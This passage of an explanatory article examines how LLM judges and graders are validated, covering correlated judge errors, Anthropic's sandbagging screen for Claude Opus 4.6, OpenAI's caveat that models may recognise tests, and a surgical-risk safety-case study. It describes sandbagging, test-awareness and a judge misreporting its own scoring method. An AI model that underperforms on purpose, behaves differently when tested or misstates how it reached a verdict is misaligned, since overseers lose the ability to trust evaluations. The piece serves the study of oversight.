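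Researchers have begun to relax this condition. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses Ising models, which come from physics, to represent how particular judges tend to agree regardless of the truth. The method can then avoid counting similar judges' verdicts as independent evidence. It still can't distinguish a failure that every judge passes from an acceptable output that every judge passes, because the verdicts are identical.

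*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every combination of error rates that is logically possible given the judges' verdicts, without assuming anything about how their errors are related. For example, if two judges disagree on 20% of outputs, at least one of them must be wrong on 10% or more of all outputs. This method can prove that a judge is bad without any human labels, but it can't prove that a judge is good, since two judges that pass every output never disagree, even if they miss every failure.

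### How AI companies check their graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the safety evaluations the company ran before release. One of them, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, looked for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from Anthropic's tests of dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from Opus 4.6, two earlier snapshots of it and a version trained only to be helpful. A researcher then followed up every transcript that Sonnet 4.5 scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour.

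The low thresholds make it less likely that a suspicious transcript will go unreviewed. But following up flagged transcripts measures only precision. To measure the miss rate, Anthropic would need transcripts in which it already knew that a model had sandbagged, perhaps because researchers had told the model to, and those might be easier to recognise than spontaneous sandbagging. Anthropic describes this evaluation as "lightweight".

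The sample is also small for rare behaviour. If a model sandbagged in one transcript in ten thousand, even a perfect grader would have less than a 10% chance of finding an example in 1,000 transcripts. If a perfect grader found nothing, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%. That limit would double to 0.6% if the grader caught half of all cases, and the developer could not set a limit if the grader's miss rate were unknown.

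OpenAI acknowledged a related problem on 9 September 2026, when it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognise a test. OpenAI also identifies which evaluations it built after training, which helps readers judge whether training could have taught the model to pass them.

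### What a judge can contribute to a safety argument

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a company often has to give a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines what a language model judge could contribute to such an argument.

In one demonstration, an AI agent plays an anaesthetist and writes a summary of a patient's risks before surgery. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries from the same record. A judge compares the summaries and gives a score out of 100 based on five criteria. If the anaesthetist agent omits a critical risk that a specialist has listed, the judge can give no more than 69 and must send the case to a person.

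The researchers found that the judge's account of its own scoring was not reliable evidence. The account described one criterion, coverage, as the number of matched risks divided by the total number of risks, but the scoring prompt, which a language model had also written, didn't specify this calculation. Clegg and colleagues recommend having ordinary software do the arithmetic so that people can trace it. They add that some steps would still depend on the model's judgment, such as recognising that "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" mean the same thing.

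Traceable arithmetic can show that a judge applied its formula correctly, but not that it caught the failures that matter. For example, a patient may once have received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give such levels, which can cause fatal lung damage in these patients. If the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agents all miss the drug in the patient's record, their summaries will match and the judge may give a high score.

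Clegg and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the agents disagree, but this would not catch a risk that every agent missed. To find such a risk, someone would have to compare the summary with the patient's record by hand, which the researchers describe as the only current way to check for omissions.
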